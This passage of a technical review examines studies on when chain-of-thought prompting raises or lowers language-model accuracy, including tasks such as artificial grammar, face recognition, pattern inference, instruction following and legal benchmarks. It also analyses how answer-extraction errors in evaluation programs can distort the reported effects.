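where $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start and $\gamma/L_{\text{eff}}$ is how much it rises per step. Their values for GPT-4o imply a rate of 2% that rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The table compares this with a constant error rate chosen to match the result at depth 10.

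| Depth | GPT-4o's accuracy | Constant error of 2.5% | Rising error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| 30 | 34% | 47% | 34% |
| 50 | Under 10% beyond this depth | 29% | 10% |

Assuming a constant error rate clearly overestimates accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that the error rate rises because the model loses track of the current state as its attention spreads over more text. A rising rate fits the accuracy curve well, but they estimated the rate from that same curve, so the fit doesn't confirm their explanation. By their own calculation, the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise. Deeper puzzles are also harder to search, which could lower accuracy even if the model tracked every state perfectly.

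Training on solutions of the ideal length added only 0.9 points, and prompts that encouraged longer reasoning added 0.8. Letting the models use tools raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%, a much larger advantage than the solver had on most of Sprague and colleagues' tasks. These figures compare chain-of-thought with tools, so they show where chain-of-thought becomes inaccurate, but not that answering directly would do better. A direct answer to a 30-move puzzle would probably fail even more often. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may manage longer puzzles.

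### Harvard's logic dataset

On a logic dataset from Harvard, models trained to answer directly did better on long problems than models trained to reason first. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, generated 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned (further trained) one set of models to write the proof before the verdict and another to give only the verdict. They trained both sets on statements with shorter proofs, then tested them on statements with longer ones. This study tests trained reasoning in a formal language, so it is only indirect evidence about prompting.

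The title describes two shapes of task. A "boule" is broad and shallow, with many different problems that take few steps. A "baguette" is narrow and deep. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, using the 7-billion-parameter version for the pigeonhole problems and the 32-billion one for the rest:

| Type of statement | Shape | Direct | With proof | Proofs with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
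| Any propositional statement | Broad | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Only "if … then" | Broad | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Is this item in the list? | Narrow | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow, very deep | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

In pigeonhole problems, the model must decide whether some hole must hold two pigeons, given which holes each pigeon may use. The direct model leads by 47 points, but half of the proofs reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without a verdict and were scored as wrong. About 72% of the finished proofs reached the right verdict. If the unfinished ones had been right as often, the gap would shrink to about 11 points. To close it, about 95% of them would have to be right, which seems unlikely, so the direct model's lead is probably real. But most of its size comes from proofs that hit the token limit.

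Tong and colleagues also calculate bounds on accuracy that give true and false statements equal weight. On pigeonhole problems, the direct model still leads, with 90.5% against at most 59.4%. The bounds account for uncertainty about which unfinished proofs belonged to true statements, but they still count every unfinished proof as an error, so they don't show how a higher limit would affect accuracy.

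The largest gain in the table needs a similar correction. In training, 99% of the "if … then" statements were true, compared with 14% in the test. The direct model seems to have learned to answer "true" most of the time. With equal weight on true and false statements, the advantage of writing a proof drops from 42 points to between 7 and 11.

To explain the pattern, Tong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on the simpler task of following chains of relations. With more separate chains, the model that answered directly got worse at longer distances, while the reasoning model, which wrote out a whole chain, did not. With longer chains, the written text diluted the relevant information. When the network's width was doubled, the direct model could handle chains twice as long, but the reasoning model could handle chains only about 1.4 times as long. A summary from Harvard's Kempner Institute,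 *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), presents this dilution as the likely reason long traces hurt. In the paper, Tong and colleagues are more cautious and say the errors on deep logic problems point strongly to proofs that don't end.

The direct model may also have had an easier task than the name "deep" suggests. Tong and colleagues built all 51,000 pigeonhole statements from just 36 sets of conditions by bracketing the parts in every possible way, which changes the length of the proof but not the verdict. A direct model could therefore learn which of the 36 sets are true and recognise them in the test without proving anything, while the other model had to write a new and longer proof each time. Keeping some of the 36 sets out of training entirely would show whether the direct model can solve pigeonhole problems or has only memorised the answers.

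## On which tasks does it harm?

Chain-of-thought prompting lowers performance mainly on tasks that involve working out a rule from examples, judging images, or following detailed instructions about the form of an answer. A few of these losses are nearly as large as the gains in mathematics. Others are small, or come from experiments where the scoring program may have treated answers with and without chain-of-thought differently.

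### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

People who describe a face in words can become worse at recognising it. In one experiment, 38% of those who wrote a description later picked out the right person, compared with 64% of those who did something else. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used findings like this to look for tasks on which chain-of-thought might harm models. They built larger versions of six tasks on which deliberation makes people worse, then tested models on them with and without reasoning.

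| Task | What the model does | Effect of chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | Judges whether a string follows the same hidden rules as 15 examples | Lower accuracy for seven of eight models |
| Face recognition | Finds the same person among five faces | Lower accuracy for all six models |
| Rule with exceptions | Learns the labels of ten vehicles by trial and error | Slower learning for all three models |
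| Logical inconsistency | Judges whether two statements can both be true | Large gains for two models, small mixed changes for three |
| Water glasses | Picks the water level at which two glasses would pour at the same angle | No clear change |
| Choosing a flat | Picks the best of four flats, each described by 80 statements | Mostly gains, with one model collapsing |

### Artificial grammar

Each grammar is a small network of points joined by lettered arrows, and every route from start to finish spells a valid string, such as DGBDC. Liu's team generated 100 grammars. For each one, the model saw 15 valid strings and judged whether 44 new ones were valid, one at a time. Half of the new strings were valid and half had one letter changed, so guessing would score 50% on the 4,400 problems. The two prompts differed only in their last line. One asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the other asked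 for reasoning first.

| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | CoT effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | −6.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% | −2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 |

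Every model scored between 52% and 68% with chain-of-thought. GPT-4o lost the most, largely because it was the only model that did very well when answering directly. The small effects at the bottom of the table are weak evidence either way. Liu and colleagues count Llama 3 8B's 1.8-point loss as significant but give Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.8-point gain a p-value of 0.969, which suggests they tested only for losses.

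Scoring errors could produce a 2-point loss but are unlikely to explain GPT-4o's loss. To account for all of it, the scoring program would have had to find no answer in about 26% of the reasoned outputs, or read about 31% of them as the opposite answer. Truncation on that scale also seems unlikely, because the limit was 1,000 tokens and the failed output that the researchers print is well under that and ends with a clear "No". The error in that output is in the reasoning. GPT-4o generated the false statement that all the example strings have seven letters, when several have five or six, and rejected a valid six-letter string as too short.

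The loss also persisted under several changes to the test. At higher temperatures, GPT-4o still scored about 88% when answering directly and 64% with chain-of-thought. On simpler grammars, reasoning lowered its accuracy by 12 percentage points with five points in the grammar and by 17 with four, while with three it scored perfectly either way. Telling it to look for pairs of neighbouring letters, a good strategy for this task, raised its chain-of-thought accuracy only to 68.4%.

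Liu and colleagues suggest that language expresses simple, broad patterns well but complex statistical ones poorly. A direct answer may draw on many weak cues at once, while a written analysis has to turn them into rules, which can work very badly, as the printed example shows. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment tests only the result, not the mechanism.

The most quoted figure from this work, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two different models, so it does not isolate the effect of chain-of-thought. o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0% on the same 440 problems. In a separate test on what appears to be the same subset, GPT-4o with chain-of-thought scored 62.5%. If so, chain-of-thought lowered GPT-4o's score by 31.5 points, and the other 4.8 points are the difference between the two models. The 440 problems come from only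 ten grammars, so they are less informative than 440 unrelated questions.

### A rule with exceptions

In the vehicle task, the model reads a description of a vehicle, assigns it to class A or B and learns whether it was right. It goes through the same ten vehicles until it labels them all correctly or has made 15 passes. One feature, such as whether the vehicle drives on glaciers or in jungles, predicts the class for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also has a unique number plate, and the earlier answers stay in the prompt, so the model can label every vehicle correctly by looking up its plate.

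Over 240 lists, GPT-4o took an average of 2.9 passes when answering directly and 12.5 with chain-of-thought, an increase of 331%. Chain-of-thought increased the number of passes by 178% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 129% for Claude 3 Opus. The GPT-4o increase is probably an underestimate because the model often failed to finish within 15 passes.

Needing a perfect pass makes this measure very sensitive to extraction errors. If the program misread one answer in ten, a model that knew every label would still have a perfect pass only 35% of the time. But two results show that misreading is not the cause. GPT-4o's accuracy with chain-of-thought levelled off at about eight vehicles in ten, exactly what a model would score by following the imperfect rule. And adding instructions about the number plate made the problem disappear:

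| Added instruction | Passes, direct | Passes, chain-of-thought | Lists learned with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 12.5 | – |
| Focus on the number plate | 4.2 | 10.5 | 11 of 30 |
| Check for an earlier vehicle with the same plate | 2.2 | 3.6 | 14 of 15 |
| Both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 15 of 15 |

With both instructions, GPT-4o made no mistakes on the second pass in any of the 15 trials, so the scoring must work on reasoned outputs. The default prompt leads the model to choose a bad strategy, and a user who knows the right one can correct it.

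Liu and colleagues attribute the choice to a bias toward general rules, which people also show when they try to explain what they see. This fits poorly with one of their own checks, in which they replaced the plate with a "plate type" that was always 0 for class A and 1 for class B, a simple rule with no exceptions. With direct answering, GPT-4o learned the labels in 1.8 passes on average, but with chain-of-thought it failed to learn them within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials. It seems to have relied on features that sounded meaningful. In one output printed in the paper, it reasons about whether a vehicle is suited to heavy commercial use, which it associates with the name "Class A". Neutral labels might therefore reduce the harm.

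The two conditions also differed in what the prompt contained, because earlier outputs stayed in it. In the chain-of-thought condition, these included pages of the model's own mistaken reasoning. Deleting that reasoning and keeping the answers would show how much of the delay it caused.

### Faces

For the face task, the researchers generated 500 problems with an image model. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of traits such as age, hair and eye colour, so a model could not identify the right one from words alone. Chain-of-thought lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 51.2% for GPT-4o, from 66.0% to 54.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 44.0% to 29.6% for Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%. Two InternVL2 models scored below the 20% expected from guessing both with and without chain-of-thought, often because they answered that all the images showed the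 same person, so little can be concluded about reasoning from their results.

These losses are large, but misread answers could account for part of them. Neither prompt specified how to name the chosen image. The leftmost candidate is "Image 2" in the answer key because the original face counts as the first image, but a model could easily number the candidates from 1. If models did this more often when they reasoned step by step, the program would misread more of those answers.

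Liu and colleagues also tested for confusion about the order of the images, using a version of the task that showed two faces and asked whether they belonged to the same person. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72% to 62%, which suggests a real loss, but with only 100 problems the difference could be due to chance.

Another check undermines the proposed explanation. When the candidates had different descriptions, describing the face should have helped, because hair colour or age could rule out most of the wrong answers. Instead, GPT-4o fell from 61% to 32%, a bigger loss than on the harder version. The researchers take this as evidence that the effect generalises, but it is at least as good evidence that something other than the limits of language is lowering the scores. Numbering is an obvious possibility. The comparison with humans is also loose, since people in the original experiment had to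 remember the face and the model can still see it.

### How well does the human analogy predict?

Taken at face value, the analogy implied harm on all six tasks, and harm appeared on three. On logical inconsistency, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements and from 51.4% to 94.3% on another, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly lost between 3 and 8 points. Liu and colleagues note that the losses came from the models with the best scores under direct prompting, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Opus under direct prompting on all three sets and still gained slightly from chain-of-thought. The water-glass test had 100 problems, too few to detect moderate effects.

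On the task of choosing flats, reasoning helped both Claude models and made little difference to GPT-4o except on the easiest choices, where GPT-4o gained 7 points. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest choices, but the researchers report that it often failed to return an answer after reasoning, so its low score there reflects missing answers rather than bad decisions.

"Mind Your Step (by Step)" suggests that step-by-step reasoning harms models when they share the limitation that makes such reasoning harm people. For instance, people without training in logic struggle to spot inconsistencies, but models have read a great deal of logic and so may not share that limitation. This refined hypothesis fits all six tasks, but it needs testing on new ones because it is easy to find some difference between people and models that explains a result already known.

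A statistical test supports the analogy less strongly than it seems to. The researchers collected 50 comparisons from their six tasks and drew 100,000 random samples of the same size from Sprague and colleagues' results. No sample had a worse average effect than the 50 comparisons, but Sprague and colleagues' results include mathematics and symbolic tasks, so their average is a sizeable gain. The published tables give accuracies for 47 of the 50 comparisons, and the average effect across those is −0.3 points. Leaving out Llama's missing answers on the flats and the comparison between o1-preview and GPT-4o changes the average to a gain of 2.8 points. So tasks that trip up people who think aloud seem to benefit less from chain-of-thought than the usual benchmarks do, and about as little as commonsense questions. The analogy is a good way to find tasks that chain-of-thought might harm, but each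 one still needs its own test.

### Inferring a pattern from examples

Artificial grammar and the vehicle task both require the model to learn a rule from examples. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of learning on a much larger scale, with 16 models and nine datasets. In each problem, the model is given several inputs with their outputs and must produce the output for a new input. In one problem, the rule is to keep everything after the first zero in a list, so [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] becomes [41, 0, 89]. The examples contain no reasoning in either condition.

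| Dataset | What the rule transforms | Direct, average | Chain-of-thought, average | CoT effect | GPT-4o's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) | Grids | 10.0% | 7.5% | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MiniARC | Small grids | 17.1% | 10.4% | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| 1D-ARC | Single rows | 41.3% | 34.9% | −6.4 | +1.9 |
| RAVEN | Rows of symbols | 17.3% | 7.4% | −9.9 | −11.9 |
| List Functions | Lists of numbers | 44.6% | 38.8% | −5.8 | −4.3 |
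| SCAN | Commands into actions | 62.8% | 60.0% | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| MiniSCAN | Invented words | 20.9% | 17.2% | −3.7 | −15.2 |
| COGS | Sentences into a formal notation | 19.7% | 14.9% | −4.9 | −3.6 |
| SALT | Sentences into an invented language | 37.7% | 34.2% | −3.6 | −4.3 |

This ARC is unrelated to the ARC-Challenge science questions. The average loss is about 5 points, and GPT-4o's is about the same, so weak models alone don't explain the loss. On the two datasets where the number of examples could vary, the gap grew as Zheng and colleagues added more examples.

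This result is consistent with the gains that Sprague and colleagues found on symbolic tasks. Those tasks mostly specify what to do, and the steps help the model do it accurately, whereas here the model must first discover the rule. When the researchers tested the two parts separately on List Functions and MiniSCAN, models were consistently worse at inferring the rule than at applying a rule given to them.

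Both prompts asked for JSON, which can interfere with reasoning only in the chain-of-thought condition. Lee and colleagues' open models lost 3.9 points to structured formats, nearly as much as the 5 points lost here. Unparsed answers may also have contributed to the loss. Mistral Small 3 scored 47.5% on the 901 problems of 1D-ARC with direct answering, but exactly 0% with ReAct, a prompt that has the model alternate between thoughts and actions. A model that can solve nearly half the problems is unlikely to get every one wrong through bad reasoning. This model's chain-of-thought scores show no such collapse, but a smaller number of unparsed answers could still have lowered them.

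### Does reasoning push the examples too far away?

Zheng and colleagues propose that the reasoning makes the pattern harder to continue by separating the examples from the answer. To test this, they had six models write irrelevant text before answering, either up to eight Shakespeare sonnets or a countdown from as high as 400. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer, which supports the idea. But on MiniARC and COGS, models did better after reciting poetry than after reasoning, even when the poetry was longer. The distance between examples and answer can't explain that, so something in the reasoning must have done harm, unless the reasoning made the answers harder to parse.

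They then collected the models' reasoning, used GPT-4o-mini to remove any final answers, and placed the rest before the examples. When the models answered directly from this prompt, accuracy recovered substantially but stayed below that of ordinary direct answering.

The recovery is weaker evidence for the distance explanation than it looks. Moving the reasoning into the prompt also leaves a short, easily parsed output with no reasoning in the JSON, so accuracy would rise even if format had caused the loss. The remaining gap is more informative because both conditions now produce the same kind of short answer and differ only in whether the prompt includes the model's own earlier reasoning. That reasoning seems to mislead the model. Repeating the examples after the reasoning, just before the answer, would test distance more directly.

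Models also often reached the right answer after stating the wrong rule. On MiniSCAN with chain-of-thought, they inferred and applied the rule correctly on only 5.3% of questions but answered 16.7% correctly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can continue a pattern it can't describe, and that this ability produces many correct answers despite bad reasoning. This explanation fits the grammar results well. Their count for List Functions probably overstates how often this happens, because they tested each stated rule on all the available inputs, so a rule that worked for the question but failed on other inputs counted as wrong.

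### Following instructions about form

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow instructions about the form of an answer, such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas, with and without step-by-step reasoning. It used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions with more complicated requirements, checked partly by a judge model. The scores are the share of requirements met.

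| Model | IFEval, no reasoning | IFEval, chain-of-thought | CoT effect, IFEval | CoT effect, ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | −16.2 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | −8.3 | −6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | −7.0 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | +3.4 | −2.1 |

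With CoT prompting, accuracy fell for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for all 14 on ComplexBench. These results depend heavily on which text the scoring program checked. The CoT prompt asked for the reasoning after "THINK:" and the answer after "ANSWER:". If the program checked both parts, a comma in the reasoning would break a no-comma rule even if the answer had none.

Li and colleagues write that they scored the answer, but one of their printed examples contradicts this. The task was a haiku in Italian without commas. The haiku has no commas, but the output failed the comma rule, and the accompanying analysis blames commas in the reasoning. The same output passed the Italian-only rule although its reasoning was in English. In another example, the output passed a rule to repeat the request before answering, although the reasoning came first. So the scoring program seems to have checked only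 the answer in some cases and the reasoning as well in at least one.

The most common failures reported include exceeding word limits, using capitals in lowercase-only tasks and adding English to foreign-language answers. Models may make these errors in their final answers, but scoring the reasoning along with the answer would produce the same list. Llama 3 8B's results also suggest that the reasoning may have been scored, since the model lost 16 points on the benchmark that a program checks and only 1 on the harder one. Rescoring the stored outputs with everything before "ANSWER:" removed would show whether the answers themselves contain the errors.

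At least one of the failures that Li and colleagues print is real. Asked to repeat a request without using commas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied one more sentence with thinking than without, and that sentence contained a comma. Li and colleagues classify this as neglecting a simple rule while concentrating on content, but the model had only copied the request more fully.

They attribute the harm to reasoning drawing attention away from the requirements. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, and the weights on the words stating the requirements were usually lower when the model answered after reasoning. Any long text would lower them, because the weights add up to 1 and are spread over more tokens. Stronger evidence is that the drop was larger on average where reasoning had done harm. But this analysis covers only two very small models. The length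 of the reasoning also had no meaningful relation to performance, which is hard to reconcile with a simple loss of attention over distance.

They also trained a classifier for each model to predict when reasoning would help. Using it recovered much of the loss, but on IFEval 10 of the 13 models listed still scored lower than without reasoning. This comparison is rough because the scores with the classifier cover only half the questions. For this kind of task, leaving out the step-by-step prompt is simpler and usually at least as good.

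### Locating and counting objects in images

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared direct answering with chain-of-thought for 14 models on 12 kinds of image task. Chain-of-thought lowered the models' average score by 4.8 points on counting objects, 4.6 on locating an object and 3.3 on questions that combine an image with general knowledge. It raised the average by 6.1 points on mathematics, 4.9 on questions about several images and 2.9 on science.

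The counting result is the most convincing of the three losses. Both prompts asked for the number in the same kind of box, and a printed output shows an error that extraction could not have caused. Given a picture with nine objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven, one by one, and answered 7. One plausible explanation is that a model writing a list stops when the list looks complete. With 200 questions and one run of each, the size of the loss is uncertain. It is also uncertain for the knowledge questions, where the two prompts also match.

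Locating objects is different because the model must give the coordinates of a rectangle, which can be written in several ways. In the printed example, the correct answer gives a corner, a width and a height. InternVL3-38B seems to use that form when it answers directly, but with chain-of-thought it gives two opposite corners, apparently on another scale. If those numbers are thousandths of the image's width and height and the photo measures 640 by 427 pixels, the chain-of-thought rectangle overlaps the correct one well and the direct one barely touches it. A scoring program that read both answers in the same form would rank the worse one higher. The prompts also ask for an option letter, although the task has no options. The 4.6-point loss could therefore come entirely from the format.

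Jin and colleagues explain the harm with a pattern they call "look light, think heavy": as reasoning models write, they look back at the image less and attend more to their own text. The evidence comes from mathematical and logical problems, but chain-of-thought raises accuracy on mathematics, so this shift alone can't explain why reasoning helps with geometry and harms counting. A simpler explanation is that counting depends almost entirely on what the model sees, so the reasoning steps add nothing and each one is another chance for a mistake.

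### Ranking the losses

The order here reflects how well the evidence rules out extraction, format and length as the cause, regardless of how large the loss is.

| Rank | Task | Best evidence that the harm is real | What could still distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule with exceptions | Accuracy stalls where the imperfect rule would put it, and a better prompt restores perfect scores | Old reasoning left in the prompt |
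| 2 | Artificial grammar | Matched yes-or-no answers, and a loss too large for plausible scoring errors | Unparsed answers, for the models with losses of about 2 points |
| 3 | Inferring patterns | Nine datasets agree, and reasoning moved into the prompt still harms | JSON restricts only the reasoned outputs |
| 4 | Counting objects and image questions that need knowledge | Matched answer formats | Only 200 questions each, with one run |
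| 5 | Face recognition | GPT-4o also scored lower when it had only to say whether two faces matched | Image numbering, and a larger loss where words should help |
| 6 | Instructions about form | Nearly all models lose on two benchmarks | The program may have checked the reasoning |
| 7 | Locating objects | The average falls over 14 models | Different coordinate systems in the two conditions |

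## How can a reported reversal between task types be checked?

Either the gain or the loss in a reported reversal can be false while the other is real, so a reader has to check both. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) reports a large reversal on legal tasks in enough detail to test much of it, which makes it a good case to practise on.

### A gain on contracts, a loss on court rulings

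Vaddi tested nine mostly small models. In ContractNLI, the model reads a contract clause and decides whether it entails a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. In CaseHOLD, it reads part of a court opinion with a citation hidden and picks the matching legal holding (what the cited court decided) from options A to E. On a third task, about human rights violations, average accuracy was under 6% with every prompt, which is too low to say much. These are the averages over the nine models:

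| Prompt | Token limit | Contract entailment | Legal holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 128 | 57.0% | 53.7% |
| Three examples with answers only | 128 | 60.8% | 53.2% |
| Passages found by keyword search | 256 | 62.7% | 45.6% |
| Passages found by similarity of meaning | 256 | 61.9% | 45.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 512 | 65.5% | 37.7% |

The CoT effect is +8.5 points on entailment and −16.0 on holdings, a difference of 24.5. The paper reports a reversal of 28 points, but that is the gap between 65.5% and 37.7%, which also depends on how hard each test is. Vaddi suggests that entailment needs logical reasoning, while on holdings most models lose track of the multiple-choice format as they reason, which would mean that part of the loss comes from format.

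### The gain depends on a few models

This table gives the CoT effects for one of three random samples of 500 questions per task. The paper reports unparsed rates only as averages over all five prompts.

| Model | Effect, entailment | Effect, holdings | Unparsed, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-9B | +43.8 | +0.6 | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +14.2 | +19.2 | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +14.0 | −21.0 | 0.1% |
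| Gemma-3n-E4B | +4.8 | −17.8 | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.4 | −37.2 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-A3B | +1.0 | −32.0 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | −18.6 | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | −4.2 | −25.2 | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9.0 | −8.8 | 0.3% |
| Average | +7.4 | −15.6 | |

Nemotron scored only 10% on entailment when answering directly, although guessing would give 33%. The scoring program counted unparsed answers as wrong, and Vaddi attributes the low score to them. Without Nemotron, the average gain falls from 7.4 points to 2.9. (Over all three samples, it falls from 8.5 to 4.0.)

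Haiku's 14-point gain is doubtful for the same reason. If all its chain-of-thought outputs were readable, about 16% of its outputs under the other prompts were unreadable, which could account for the whole gain. Without Haiku and Nemotron, the average gain is 1.3 points. Only three of the nine models show both a significant gain on entailment and a significant loss on holdings. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, scored below chance on entailment when it answered directly.

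If the scores are right, chain-of-thought clearly has a worse effect on holdings than on entailment, but it may not help on entailment at all. When the nine models are treated as a sample, the average difference between a model's two effects is 23.1 points, with a standard error of 5.6, while the entailment gain is 7.4 points, with a standard error of 5.2.

### Which letter did the program read?

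The extraction program first checks whether the whole output exactly matches a valid label. If not, it searches the text for labels, ignoring case, and takes the first one it finds. This works for a direct answer of "C", but if the output rules out option A before choosing C, the program returns A. If it also ignores case for single letters, even the word "a" could count as option A.

Unparsed answers can't explain the loss on holdings. No model's unparsed rate on that task averaged more than 0.6% over the five prompts, so even if every failure came from chain-of-thought, the rate for that prompt would be only about 3%. But a low unparsed rate shows only that the program found a label, and it can find one in any output that mentions an option, even if the output reached the 512-token limit before its conclusion. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for legal concepts, their relation to the question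 and relevant principles before the answer, so some outputs probably were cut off.

A program can easily misread an answer without reporting an error. The MMLU-Pro parser in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of models from the company Liquid AI, has an exception for "A: Let's think step by step", where "A" stands for "answer". Without that exception, a program could record the response as option A.

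How many misread answers would it take to produce the whole loss? Assume that chain-of-thought has no effect on true accuracy, and that a misread answer is right one time in five. If the program misreads a share $m$ of the outputs, then

$$0.377 = (1-m)\times 0.537 + m\times 0.20, \qquad m \approx 0.47$$

So the program would have to misread about 47% of the chain-of-thought outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 64.9% to 27.7% over the three samples, it would have to misread 83%. Those error rates are implausible for a well-designed extractor but possible for one that takes the first label it finds in a discussion of five options.

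The paper's token counts also suggest that the problem extends beyond the chain-of-thought prompt. The models produced 26.7 million output tokens in about 165,000 calls, an average of 161 per call. The five prompts had equal numbers of calls, so even if every chain-of-thought output used all 512 tokens, the other four prompts must have averaged at least 74. A label takes only a few tokens, so many of those outputs must have contained more than a label. Longer outputs give the program more chances to pick the wrong label, which would fit the fall in holdings accuracy as the limit rises from 128 to 256 and then 512 tokens. The retrieved passages may also have distracted the models, so the pattern is only suggestive.

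Haiku's results fit this explanation too. It scored 54% on holdings with chain-of-thought but 34% when answering directly, far below the 58% of the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Vaddi suggests Haiku is better at keeping to the answer format while it reasons. That would explain its high chain-of-thought score but not its low direct one. Haiku may have included explanations under the direct prompt as well, and the program may have misread them.

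The first-label rule could also distort the entailment results, in the opposite direction. A model that starts by listing the three possible relationships will usually name entailment first, whatever it concludes. The reported gain on that task could therefore be too small for some models, even though unparsed direct answers inflate it for others.

### The same mistake on MMLU

This kind of rule has already produced one false reversal. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, two of which are also in the legal study. An early draft reported large gains in mathematics and large losses on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Its program took the first stand-alone capital letter from A to D as the model's answer, so it returned A whenever a model went through the options in order, regardless of the model's conclusion.

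Kurtulush then rescored the outputs with a rule that finds the last "Answer" marker and takes the letter there. The losses disappeared, and the six effects on MMLU and ARC-Challenge now range from 0.0 to +4.6 points. The gains in mathematics are still between 54 and 68 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the effect is +4.6 on MMLU and zero on ARC-Challenge.

This doesn't prove that the legal result is wrong too. A model answering CaseHOLD questions directly may rely on the overall similarity between the passage and a holding, and a small model may stop using that similarity once it starts discussing legal principles. The five holdings may also be similar enough that step-by-step reasoning leads a model to the wrong one.

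### What would settle the legal case

The quickest check is to count how often the program extracted each letter. CaseHOLD's correct answers are spread evenly over the five options, so each option should be correct about 20% of the time. If the program returned A for half of the chain-of-thought outputs but only a fifth of the direct ones, it would probably be misreading the chain-of-thought outputs. A model can also have a real bias toward A, so someone would still have to read some of the outputs.

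The decisive test is to rescore the stored outputs from both conditions with a second call to a small model that can return only A to E or "no answer", and to check at least 100 outputs per condition by hand. The evaluator should also rerun outputs that reached the token limit, with the limit raised to at least 2,000 tokens. The loss is real if chain-of-thought accuracy on holdings stays near 38%, and there was no loss if it rises to about 54%. A result in between would mean the reversal is real but smaller.

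Other legal research doesn't settle the question. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models Chinese insider-trading cases, with or without a six-step sequence that legal experts had written. A language model then graded the reasoning. The steps raised GPT-4o's grade from 68 to 89 out of 100 and lowered that of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 94 to 60. But the prompt without the steps already asked for a complete chain of reasoning, so the study compared free reasoning with prescribed reasoning. It also measured the quality of the reasoning, not the accuracy of the answers.

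### MMLU against MMLU-Pro

In some cases the scores may be roughly right but their explanation is open to question. When Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, introduced their harder version of MMLU, they compared the CoT effect on the two tests:

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, CoT effect | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, CoT effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | +1.5 | 53.5% | +19.1 |
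| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | −0.2 | 48.4% | +15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | +1.4 | 47.5% | +8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | −3.9 | 31.5% | +3.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0% | −3.6 | 27.0% | +6.7 |

The MMLU-Pro paper took the larger gains from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU as evidence that the new test measures deeper reasoning. But the two tests differ in several ways, and each difference could change the CoT effect.

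GPT-4o gained 1.5 points from chain-of-thought prompting on MMLU and 19.1 on MMLU-Pro. MMLU has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has 9.47 on average, so lucky guesses are less common on MMLU-Pro, but this explains little of the gap. If a model guesses at random on the questions it can't solve, solving another 10% of the questions adds 7.5 points with four options and 8.9 with 9.47. At that ratio, a gain of 1.5 points on MMLU would become 1.8 on MMLU-Pro. This calculation doesn't account for the extra wrong options, which could also make answers given without step-by-step reasoning less reliable.

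MMLU-Pro requires more calculation than MMLU. New questions, taken from a science website and two collections of science and mathematics problems, make up 43% of MMLU-Pro. Mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering account for 39% of its questions, compared with 15% in MMLU. The extra calculation is probably the main cause of the reversal, since Sprague and colleagues found that most of the gain on MMLU-Pro came from questions with an equals sign.

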